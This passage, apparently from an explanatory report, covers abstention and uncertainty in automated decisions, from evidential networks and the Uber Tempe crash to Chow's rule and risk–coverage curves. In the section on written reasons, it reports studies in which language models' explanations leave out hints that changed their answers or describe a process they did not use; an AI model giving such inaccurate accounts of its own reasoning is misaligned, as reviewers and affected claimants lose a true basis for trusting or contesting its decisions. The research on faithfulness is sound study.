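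A model that recognises a shared source may still fail to allow for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even where they recognised in a separate test that the papers were connected. Asking several AI agents for a second opinion carries the same risk. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three messages from agents that share a model family or a set of documents may hold much less independent information than they seem to.

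### Two kinds of 50%

Suppose a layoff and a resignation are equally likely before a file is read. A file that contains nothing about why the job ended leaves the chance of a layoff at 50%. A file with two strong statements, one favouring a layoff by 99 to 1 and the other favouring a resignation by 99 to 1, also leaves it at 50%.

The 50% figure is right for both files, but they need different next steps. Almost any evidence would help with the first, while the second requires someone to find out why a normally reliable statement is wrong. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell which step to take.

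Some of the alternative rules also blur the distinction between conflict and ignorance. Yager's rule combines the opinions of Zadeh's doctors into 99.99% on "any of the three", almost exactly the result for two doctors who had never seen the patient. Smets's version keeps the two cases apart by assigning conflict to no label and ignorance to the set of all labels.

Evidential neural networks add a second number. For each label, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. Two formulas then apply:

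probability of a label = (its evidence + 1) ÷ (total evidence + number of labels)

uncertainty = number of labels ÷ (total evidence + number of labels)

With two labels and no evidence, each label gets a probability of 50% and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each label, the probabilities are the same, but the uncertainty is 0.02.

The main criticism is that networks don't learn this second number reliably. Training cases include the correct label but not the correct amount of evidence. The log loss of a 50% prediction is 0.69 whether the network assigns 0 or 49 units of evidence to each label, so this penalty doesn't push the total up or down. Other common penalties depend on the total, but for given probabilities they are always lower when the total is higher. Developers therefore add another penalty to hold the total down, and the total partly reflects how strong they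 made that penalty. Even an accurate total wouldn't prove that documents conflict, because both labels can be about equally likely in a familiar kind of case.

### The Tempe crash

Labels can also conflict over time. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

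| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
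| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the pedestrian as a new object. The labels conflicted about what the object was, but its successive positions showed something crossing the road whichever label was right.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concern about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit the pedestrian.

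The relabelling was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the human operator was distracted by a phone and failed to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture was a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes.

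### Language models with conflicting documents

Assistants that search for documents before answering often find contradictory ones. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liu, Ning and colleagues that this happens with 25% of questions, even when the question is clear.

When a text contradicts itself, models usually give one of the conflicting answers without mentioning the conflict. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictory sentences in collections of news articles, such as two different names for the singer of an invented band, and asked 12 models about them. With about 1,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave both answers in none of 2,400 attempts. With 25,000 words, it gave both in 13 of 2,400. No model gave both in more than about 1% of attempts at either length.

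The prompt partly explains these figures, because it asked for "only the full name". When the researchers removed that instruction in a smaller set of tests, models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority of them. The models' choice between the two contradictory sentences was also partly arbitrary. Swapping the sentences' languages could change the answer, and most models tended to disregard the Russian one.

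Models do much better when asked to look for conflicts. Östling and Kurfalı cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who found that top models then identified about 60% of planted contradictions. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with each document separately, and it found 90% of the conflicts.

Models show little of this ability in ordinary writing. Liu and colleagues had three other models write short reports from conflicting web pages. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in these reports had at least one page supporting them and another contradicting them. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement changed this share by no more than about two percentage points. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it can split a sentence that acknowledges disagreement, such as "A says yes, but B says no", into two contested claims. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap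 when models received incompatible personas to adopt. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly, but half of their ordinary answers mentioned no tension.

Offering a way to abstain helps some models more than others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that contradicted each other and included "Can't be answered" among the options. (This Schuster is not the philosopher quoted earlier.) When the models had no information about the tables' sources, seven gave that option less than 3% probability on average, and only one gave it more than 50%.

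When the tables named their sources and the models had to choose, most preferred a government agency to a social media user. Showing the social media user's table twice reversed this preference in all 13 models. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models seem to have responded to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Extra training cut this repetition effect by up to 79% in one small model.

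Detecting the conflict separately and then telling the model about it looks more promising than asking it to hedge. Liu and colleagues tested this on two-option questions about common misconceptions. Where the check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The test didn't allow abstention, so it shows only that the warning improved the choice between the two options.

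### Subtracting contradiction from support

A system from February 2026 makes abstention depend on how far the evidence favours one side. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban describe it in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which shares its title with the study of image questions mentioned earlier. A language model first splits a scientific claim into conditions and marks some of them as critical. A second model then scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system keeps the highest score of each kind and calculates:

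margin of a condition = strongest support − strongest contradiction

confidence = largest margin among the critical conditions, ignoring plus and minus signs

The system abstains when its confidence score is too low. For a claim with one condition, the score falls when support and contradiction are both strong. For example, support of 0.95 and contradiction of 0.93 leave a margin of only 0.02. But support of 0.02 and no contradiction give the same margin, so the score can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, as Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge.

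With two critical conditions, the confidence score may not reflect the conflict at all. Suppose the first condition has the same scores as before, 0.95 for support and 0.93 for contradiction, and the second has support of 0.90 and no contradiction. The confidence is the larger of the two margins between support and contradiction, 0.90. But the system counts a condition as contradicted whenever its contradiction score passes a fixed limit, however strong the support, and it refutes the claim if any critical condition is contradicted. If 0.93 passes the limit, the system refutes the claim with a confidence of 0.90 that comes entirely from evidence in the claim's favour.

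The published experiments don't test conflicting evidence separately. On one of the two datasets, about half of the system's answers were still wrong after it withheld the least confident fifth. Abdaljalil and colleagues mention using the smallest margin instead of the largest. In the example, this would give 0.02 and lead the system to abstain, but it would also withhold more answers overall. Showing the two scores separately would also make the reason for abstaining clear, since 0.95 and 0.93 indicate a conflict, while 0.02 and 0 indicate hardly any evidence.

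## Why the explanations are weak

A reader who wants to know whether a file had enough information to decide a case will probably look at the explanation. Michigan's notices gave no reason for the finding of intent, but many newer systems attach an explanation to every decision. Some explanations list how much each fact counted, and others give reasons in words. A list can describe the calculation correctly without showing whether the facts were sufficient, and written reasons may not even describe what produced the decision.

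### What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution gives each input fact, or feature, a share of the credit for a classifier's score. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together:

credit for feature j = sum, over every set S of the other features, of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

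Here p is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score among cases that share this case's values for the features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the average score, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order.

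Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that an agency overpaid a claimant. It uses two facts: whether the claimant had a second job, and whether the claimant's wage figures disagree with the employer's. Half of all claimants have a second job, half have a wage mismatch, and the two facts are independent. These are the classifier's scores:

| | No mismatch | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No second job | 10% | 20% |
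| Second job | 30% | 80% |

The average score is 35%. A claimant with a mismatch and no second job scores 20%, and the credits work out as follows:

| Order | "No second job" | "Mismatch" |
|---|---|---|
| Second job first | 35% to 15%, or −20 | 15% to 20%, or +5 |
| Mismatch first | 50% to 20%, or −30 | 35% to 50%, or +15 |
| Average | −25 | +10 |

The two credits add up to −15 points, the difference between this claimant's score of 20% and the average of 35%. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, give the general rule that ordinary Shapley values always add up to the score for a case minus the average score. The credits therefore explain why this claimant's score is below average, not whether two facts are enough to decide the claim. They also don't show whether a decision is close, because two claimants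 with scores of 49% and 51% can have almost identical credits and opposite labels.

### Credit for a fact nobody supplied

Now suppose the claimant left the second-job question blank and the database stored "no". The record is the same as before, so the credits are the same. The strongest reason for the decision, at −25 points, is an answer the claimant never gave. If leaving the question blank is unrelated to the true answer, the file supports a score of 50%. A "yes" would have given a score of 80% and reversed the label.

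The attribution describes the calculation accurately, because the stored "no" did lower the score, but the attribution is wrong about the claimant.

Storing "unknown" corrects the score but can make the explanation less informative. If the classifier handles a blank by averaging over the two possible answers, this claimant scores 50%. The blank never changes the average score, whichever order one uses, so the second-job question gets zero credit. An irrelevant fact would also get zero, but the answer to this question would move the score to 20% or 80%.

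Ordinary attributions can also ignore an input that determines how reliable a prediction is. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, X and Z, each a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. When X is 0.5, the outcome almost always falls between 0.47 and 0.53 if Z is 0.01, but it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 more than 60% of the time if Z is 1. Ordinary attributions still give X all the credit, because Z doesn't affect the average outcome.

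### Written reasons that leave out the cause

Language models can generate explanations for their answers, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, or as a justification afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

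Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one setup, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. The models often picked B for the new question too, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

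Chen and colleagues then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

Those low rates don't hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the working. Someone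 who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete, since any short text has to leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava had small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. The objection is reasonable as a point about measurement, but it does little to help a claimant, who gets one explanation and can't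 contest a factor that it omits.

Other results are more favorable to written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a second model is better at predicting the first model's answers to altered versions of a question when it can read the first model's explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming a change to the input that would change their decision. But one style of prompt produced changes that matched human reasoning more closely while being less faithful, so a convincing explanation isn't necessarily accurate.

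Explanations may be least reliable when the decision is wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were only weakly faithful, and sometimes less so when the decision was wrong.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer, which is one reason to expect these gaps. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

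### A faithful reason for an unsettled case

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. The logic must also be sound, though they accept that a model may itself reason badly.

In the example with the blank answer, the critical cause is the assumption that the claimant had no second job, so a faithful explanation would state that assumption. The reason "The wage mismatch alone is weak evidence of an overpayment" would be sensible but unfaithful, because the mismatch alone supports a score of 50%.

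A developer can test for this by running the case again with "yes" and comparing the labels. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same logic to facts added to an input, rewarding a model for mentioning an added fact if and only if that fact changed the decision. This standard misses facts that change only the confidence. An assumption that raised confidence in the same label from 55% to 95% would count as having no influence.

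Models often make such assumptions without disclosing them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time. Correct answers can hide these assumptions. *RealFin* (2026) removed necessary conditions from finance questions, and models still got some "right" because their default assumption happened to match the original question. When the researchers replaced the original answer with "None of the above", accuracy dropped sharply.

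Disclosing an assumption makes an explanation more faithful, but it doesn't justify the decision. "I assumed there was no second job, so there was probably no overpayment" accurately describes a guess. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) therefore distinguishes stating an assumption from giving a conditional answer or asking for the missing fact, and prefers the latter two even to a general refusal. A conditional answer here would be "probably not overpaid if there was no second job, probably overpaid if there was", which shows the reader that the file doesn't settle the label. According to *When to Stop Asking*, few studies of how language models respond to incomplete input check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion.

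### What explanations do to readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with various explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

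People did respond sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. This narrowed both gaps. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, presumably because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

Explanations can also raise trust in both right and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy didn't improve. The effect was milder in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

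The effect depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) began with 27 students solving visual pattern puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing its explanation as well left accuracy at 49% but raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Two larger experiments compared written explanations with a display of the AI's probability for each option. One used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In each experiment, the AI was right on six of the ten questions.

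| | Puzzles: agreed when AI was right | Puzzles: corrected AI's mistakes | LSAT: agreed when AI was right | LSAT: corrected AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many mistakes as those who read explanations. But the differences in correction rates across the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055), and each group had only 20 people. The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI models.

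The result reversed on the LSAT questions. People who read the explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI's 60% and significantly more than any other group. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal argument is easier to follow when the problem is verbal too. The probabilities may have been less useful because the AI often assigned very high ones to wrong answers.

An explanation can therefore help a reader find mistakes, at least when the reader can check it against the question. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it. If a file is incomplete, for example because a page is missing or a second job isn't mentioned, the reader has much less to check the explanation against, so the benefit may not carry over.

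### Explaining the uncertainty

A system can explain why it is uncertain instead of explaining the label. Watson and colleagues do this by dividing up the entropy, a measure of spread, instead of the score. In their example, this method attributes to Z the uncertainty that Z causes. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) had already attributed entropy to features of images. Koenen and colleagues extend the approach to predictions with several linked parts, such as a forecast for each hour of a day.

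This still doesn't reveal that the system filled in a value. For the claimant with the stored "no", entropy falls from 0.65 before either fact is known to 0.50 once both are. The Shapley formula assigns +0.06 to the mismatch and −0.21 to the second-job answer, so the explanation attributes the increase in certainty to an answer that nobody gave.

Explanations of conflicting evidence look more useful. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a method for producing them. CLUE uses a language model's attention to find the passages that most affected its verdict, labels which of them agree or disagree, and has the model explain its uncertainty by referring to them.

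To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's entropy most. A correlation of zero means that mention and effect are unrelated. When the researchers simply prompted the models to explain their uncertainty, the correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.13. CLUE raised them to as much as 0.10, which is an improvement but still weak. Human raters also found CLUE's explanations more helpful and more consistent with the evidence.

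Better ratings may not lead to better decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to check, along with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open. Some participants also read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, some ordinary explanations of its verdict, and some neither. They could accept each verdict or ask for more research. The researchers expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce acceptance of wrong verdicts, but Sun (2026) reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that they made no significant difference (p = .307). Participants in every group found the documents most useful. A system that reports a conflict should therefore show the conflicting passages as well as describe them.

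### Explaining why a case was withheld

A system that abstains can also report the reason. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that a single confidence threshold would merge. The system may have data on too few similar cases, or it may have data on plenty, but they support neither label.

The method estimates the rate in a group as (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2), where K of the N people in the training data had the outcome. If none of three people had it, the estimate is 20%, but three cases are too few to rule out a much higher rate. If none of a hundred had it, the estimate is about 1%. If 50 of 100 people with identical records had it, the estimate is 50% and the true rate is probably close to that, so either label would be wrong for about half the group.

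A reader needs to know which reason applies, because more training cases could help with the group of three, while deciding the group of 100 requires a fact that the form doesn't collect. O'Neill and Costello cite Lenders and colleagues (2024), who argue that people affected by a system need to understand why it abstained as well as why it decided.

Generic warnings don't explain why a system is uncertain. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, propose a fixed message for each of three levels of uncertainty. At the highest level, the system recommends "consulting a qualified expert before taking action". A missing page, two contradictory statements and an unfamiliar kind of case would all produce that message. Atf and Lewis tested the scheme on simulated scenarios, which can show whether the right message appears but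 not whether it helps anyone.

### Naming the missing fact

A more useful notice would read: "We have not decided your claim because your form does not show whether you had a second job. We would probably find an overpayment if you did, but probably not if you didn't." The claimant can act on this, and a reviewer can see which fact would settle the case.

Language models have difficulty finding the right fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a model has something in the text to detect, whereas a missing fact may leave no sign. In a long conversation, a model's early assumption can affect every later reply and become visible only in the final answer, if at all.

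The best evidence for this repair is the checklist that Afane and colleagues tested on the Colorado benefit claims. It made a model look for each fact that the law requires, and the model was then as accurate on incomplete cases as on complete ones. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* tries to train this habit with reasoning problems from which the researchers removed a known premise. These methods address what the system writes, but the fact-checking experiment is a reason not to assume that claimants and reviewers will make better decisions after reading such notices.

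An explanation can also name the wrong fact, as when GPT-5.2 needlessly withheld an answer because of the newborn's muscle tone. If the fact has only a few possible values, a developer can catch this error by running the case with each one. In the overpayment example, the result is 20% without a second job and 80% with one, so the notice should mention the second job.

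## When it pays to abstain, and how abstention is measured

When a system withholds a decision, someone has to review the file and the claimant has to wait. Whether it should abstain depends on how that work and delay compare with the harm a mistake would cause.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim costs an agency $200 on average, and a review by an examiner costs $10. If the classifier's label has probability p of being right, the expected costs are:

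cost of answering = (1 − p) × $200

cost of a review = $10

At 90% confidence, answering costs $20 on average, so a review is cheaper. At 98% confidence, answering costs only $4. The two costs are equal when 1 − p is 10 ÷ 200, so the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. In general:

answer when p ≥ 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of $2,000 and $100 give the same threshold. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system should never abstain if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

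The calculation assumes that examiners are always right. If they get 4% of the reviewed files wrong, a review costs $18 on average ($10 plus 4% of $200), and the threshold drops to 91%.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Demanding money from someone who owes nothing is usually worse than missing an overpayment. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of error costs. The system first calculates an expected cost for each label:

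expected cost of a label = sum, over all possible true labels, of (probability of that true label) × (cost of giving this label when that one is true)

It then picks the label with the lowest expected cost, and abstains if even that cost is higher than the cost of a review.

Suppose a wrongful demand costs $200, a missed overpayment costs $40 and a review still costs $10:

| Chance of an overpayment | Cost of "overpaid" | Cost of "not overpaid" | Cheapest choice |
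|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 | $2 | "Not overpaid" |
| 30.5% | $139 | $12.20 | Review |
| 60% | $80 | $24 | Review |
| 97% | $6 | $38.80 | "Overpaid" |

The system should now answer "overpaid" when the chance of an overpayment is above 95%, answer "not overpaid" when it is below 25%, and abstain in between.

The first two rows could describe the same claimant, the one who left the second-job question blank. Filling in "no" gives 5% and closes the claim, while averaging over both answers gives 30.5% and sends the claim to an examiner.

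*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. It proposes a separate threshold for each label, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

### Tests that deduct points for wrong answers

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and a penalty for wrong answers can remove that reward. Kalai and colleagues proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

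p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%.

This scoring rule is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a $10 review, a right answer saves the agency $10 and a wrong one costs it an extra $190. The loss is 19 times the saving, which matches the deduction for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 95%.

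The table shows three scoring scales that set the same threshold, 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the second. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the question itself should state the scoring rule, and their wording uses the third.

| Scale | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
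| Penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Smaller penalty, smaller reward | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The same arithmetic gives the threshold for any marking scheme. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 70%. India's JEE engineering entrance exam gives 3 marks for a right answer to a single-answer question and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so the threshold is 25%. If the question has four options, a blind guess breaks even on average.

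Under some schemes, test-takers choose a confidence level instead. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes one with three levels, where a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Test-takers maximize their expected score by honestly choosing the low level when they are less than 67% confident, the middle level up to 80%, and the high level above that. They have no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at the low level loses no marks.

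A rule that rewards abstention doesn't ensure that a model will abstain when it should. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could not effectively decide which JEE questions to skip, even with the marking scheme in the prompt.

Recent small models do no better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, and found that how often they abstained depended on the wording of the prompt but hardly on the stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

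Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. Larger models respond more to the threshold. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a model that never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the stated penalty, and Moon reports that abstention rates hardly changed. For now, it seems safer to have a separate program compare the confidence with the threshold.

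### The risk–coverage curve

Chow's rule needs a price for errors and a price for reviews. To judge a system without fixing those prices, researchers track two quantities:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are any good, usually lowers the risk as well. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. To build one, sort the cases by confidence and release them one at a time, starting with the most confident:

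| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 96% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 93% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 85% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 70% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, which for these ten cases is the average of the last column, 15.3%. A perfect ranking would put all seven right labels first and lower the area to 6.5%. A random order would give 30% on average, the same as the overall error rate.

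Withholding more cases can increase the risk. At 70% coverage the risk is 14%, but a stricter threshold that cuts coverage to 40% raises it to 25%, because it withholds three correct labels and keeps the confident mistake. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the cases in any band of confidence are right no more often than the cases above that band. This example fails that condition because all three cases with 80% to 90% confidence were labelled correctly, but only three of the four above them were.

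Franc and colleagues point out that the area is the expected risk if coverage is picked at random. Real operators don't pick it at random, so the area can favour the wrong system. Suppose a second classifier also gets seven of ten right, with its mistakes in sixth, seventh and tenth place. Its area is 12.2%, better than the first classifier's 15.3%. But at 70% coverage, it gets two of its seven answers wrong, while the first gets one wrong. An agency with enough examiners to review 30% of its files should choose the first.

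### Fixed coverage and fixed risk

That agency can review only a limited number of cases and wants as few errors as possible within that limit. In this fixed-coverage version of the problem, the system must answer at least a given share of cases at the lowest possible risk. In the fixed-risk version, it should answer as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit. Both versions help when nobody can put errors and reviews in the same units, as with a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time.

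In the ten cases, a risk limit of 15% allows a coverage of 70%. Someone who worked down the list and stopped at the first breach would have stopped at 30%. (Whether a limit met on past cases will hold for new ones is a separate statistical question.)

Franc and colleagues prove that both versions have the same kind of solution as Chow's cost problem. The system should choose the best available label and release it if its expected cost is below a cut-off. This is optimal because a system that releases a risky case while withholding a safer one could swap them and lower the risk without changing coverage. If several cases tie at the cut-off, the system may have to release some of them at random to hit its target.

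The cut-off can differ a lot between versions. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident on half of the files and 93% confident on the rest, and both figures are accurate. Answering everything gives an error rate of 4%, which satisfies a limit of 5%. But if an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, answering a 93% file costs the agency $14 on average, $4 more than reviewing it. A limit on the average error rate lets easy files offset hard ones, while Chow's rule judges each file separately.

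### Boundary cases and unfamiliar cases

A classifier with a confidence threshold abstains on cases near the boundary between two labels. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, contrast this with abstaining on cases far from the training data. They cite a medical system that makes no predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

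A confidence threshold would miss the mistyped $5,000 weekly wage, which got 99.995% confidence. A check for unusual inputs would miss an ordinary claim form that fits a layoff and a resignation equally well. Chow's rule handles only the ambiguous form, because it assumes the probabilities are correct, and there is little reason to trust them far from the training data.

Cases can also become unfamiliar gradually. Doku used the number of past ratings as a confidence signal for film recommendations. This signal worked well for users or films with few ratings. But when the test data came from a later period, raising the confidence threshold reduced accuracy as often as withholding cases at random did, presumably because old ratings, even many of them, are a poor guide to current tastes.

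### Why the threshold needs calibration and the curve doesn't

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the cases. In the ten cases above, the average confidence is 83% but only 70% of the labels are right. If a formula corrected this by lowering every score without changing the order, the coverage and risk columns would stay the same.

Chow's rule, by contrast, compares the score with a fixed threshold such as 95%, so changing the scores changes which cases the system answers. The system answers too many cases if the classifier is overconfident and sends too many to review if it is underconfident.

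Moon's experiment shows how large the effect can be. One measure of confidence was the probability each model gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Applying a 75% threshold to the raw probabilities scored 0.650, below the 0.75 scored by abstaining every time. Rescaling the probabilities with labelled cases first raised the score to 0.762. The rescaling hardly changed the order of the answers by confidence, so almost all of the improvement came from putting the cut-off in the right place.

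The rescaling also has to suit the questions the system will face. When Moon fitted it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to a second, which included more obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the questions and again scored less than it would have by abstaining from all of them.

Temperature scaling is a slight exception, because with three or more labels it can change the order of the cases. Scores of 1, 0 and −10 give a top probability of 73%, and scores of 1.8, 0 and 0 give 75%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 62% and 55%, which reverses the order. In practice this has little effect on the curve. Some other corrections do harm, such as histogram binning, which gives every case in a band the same score and so loses their order.

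### The distance from a perfect ranking

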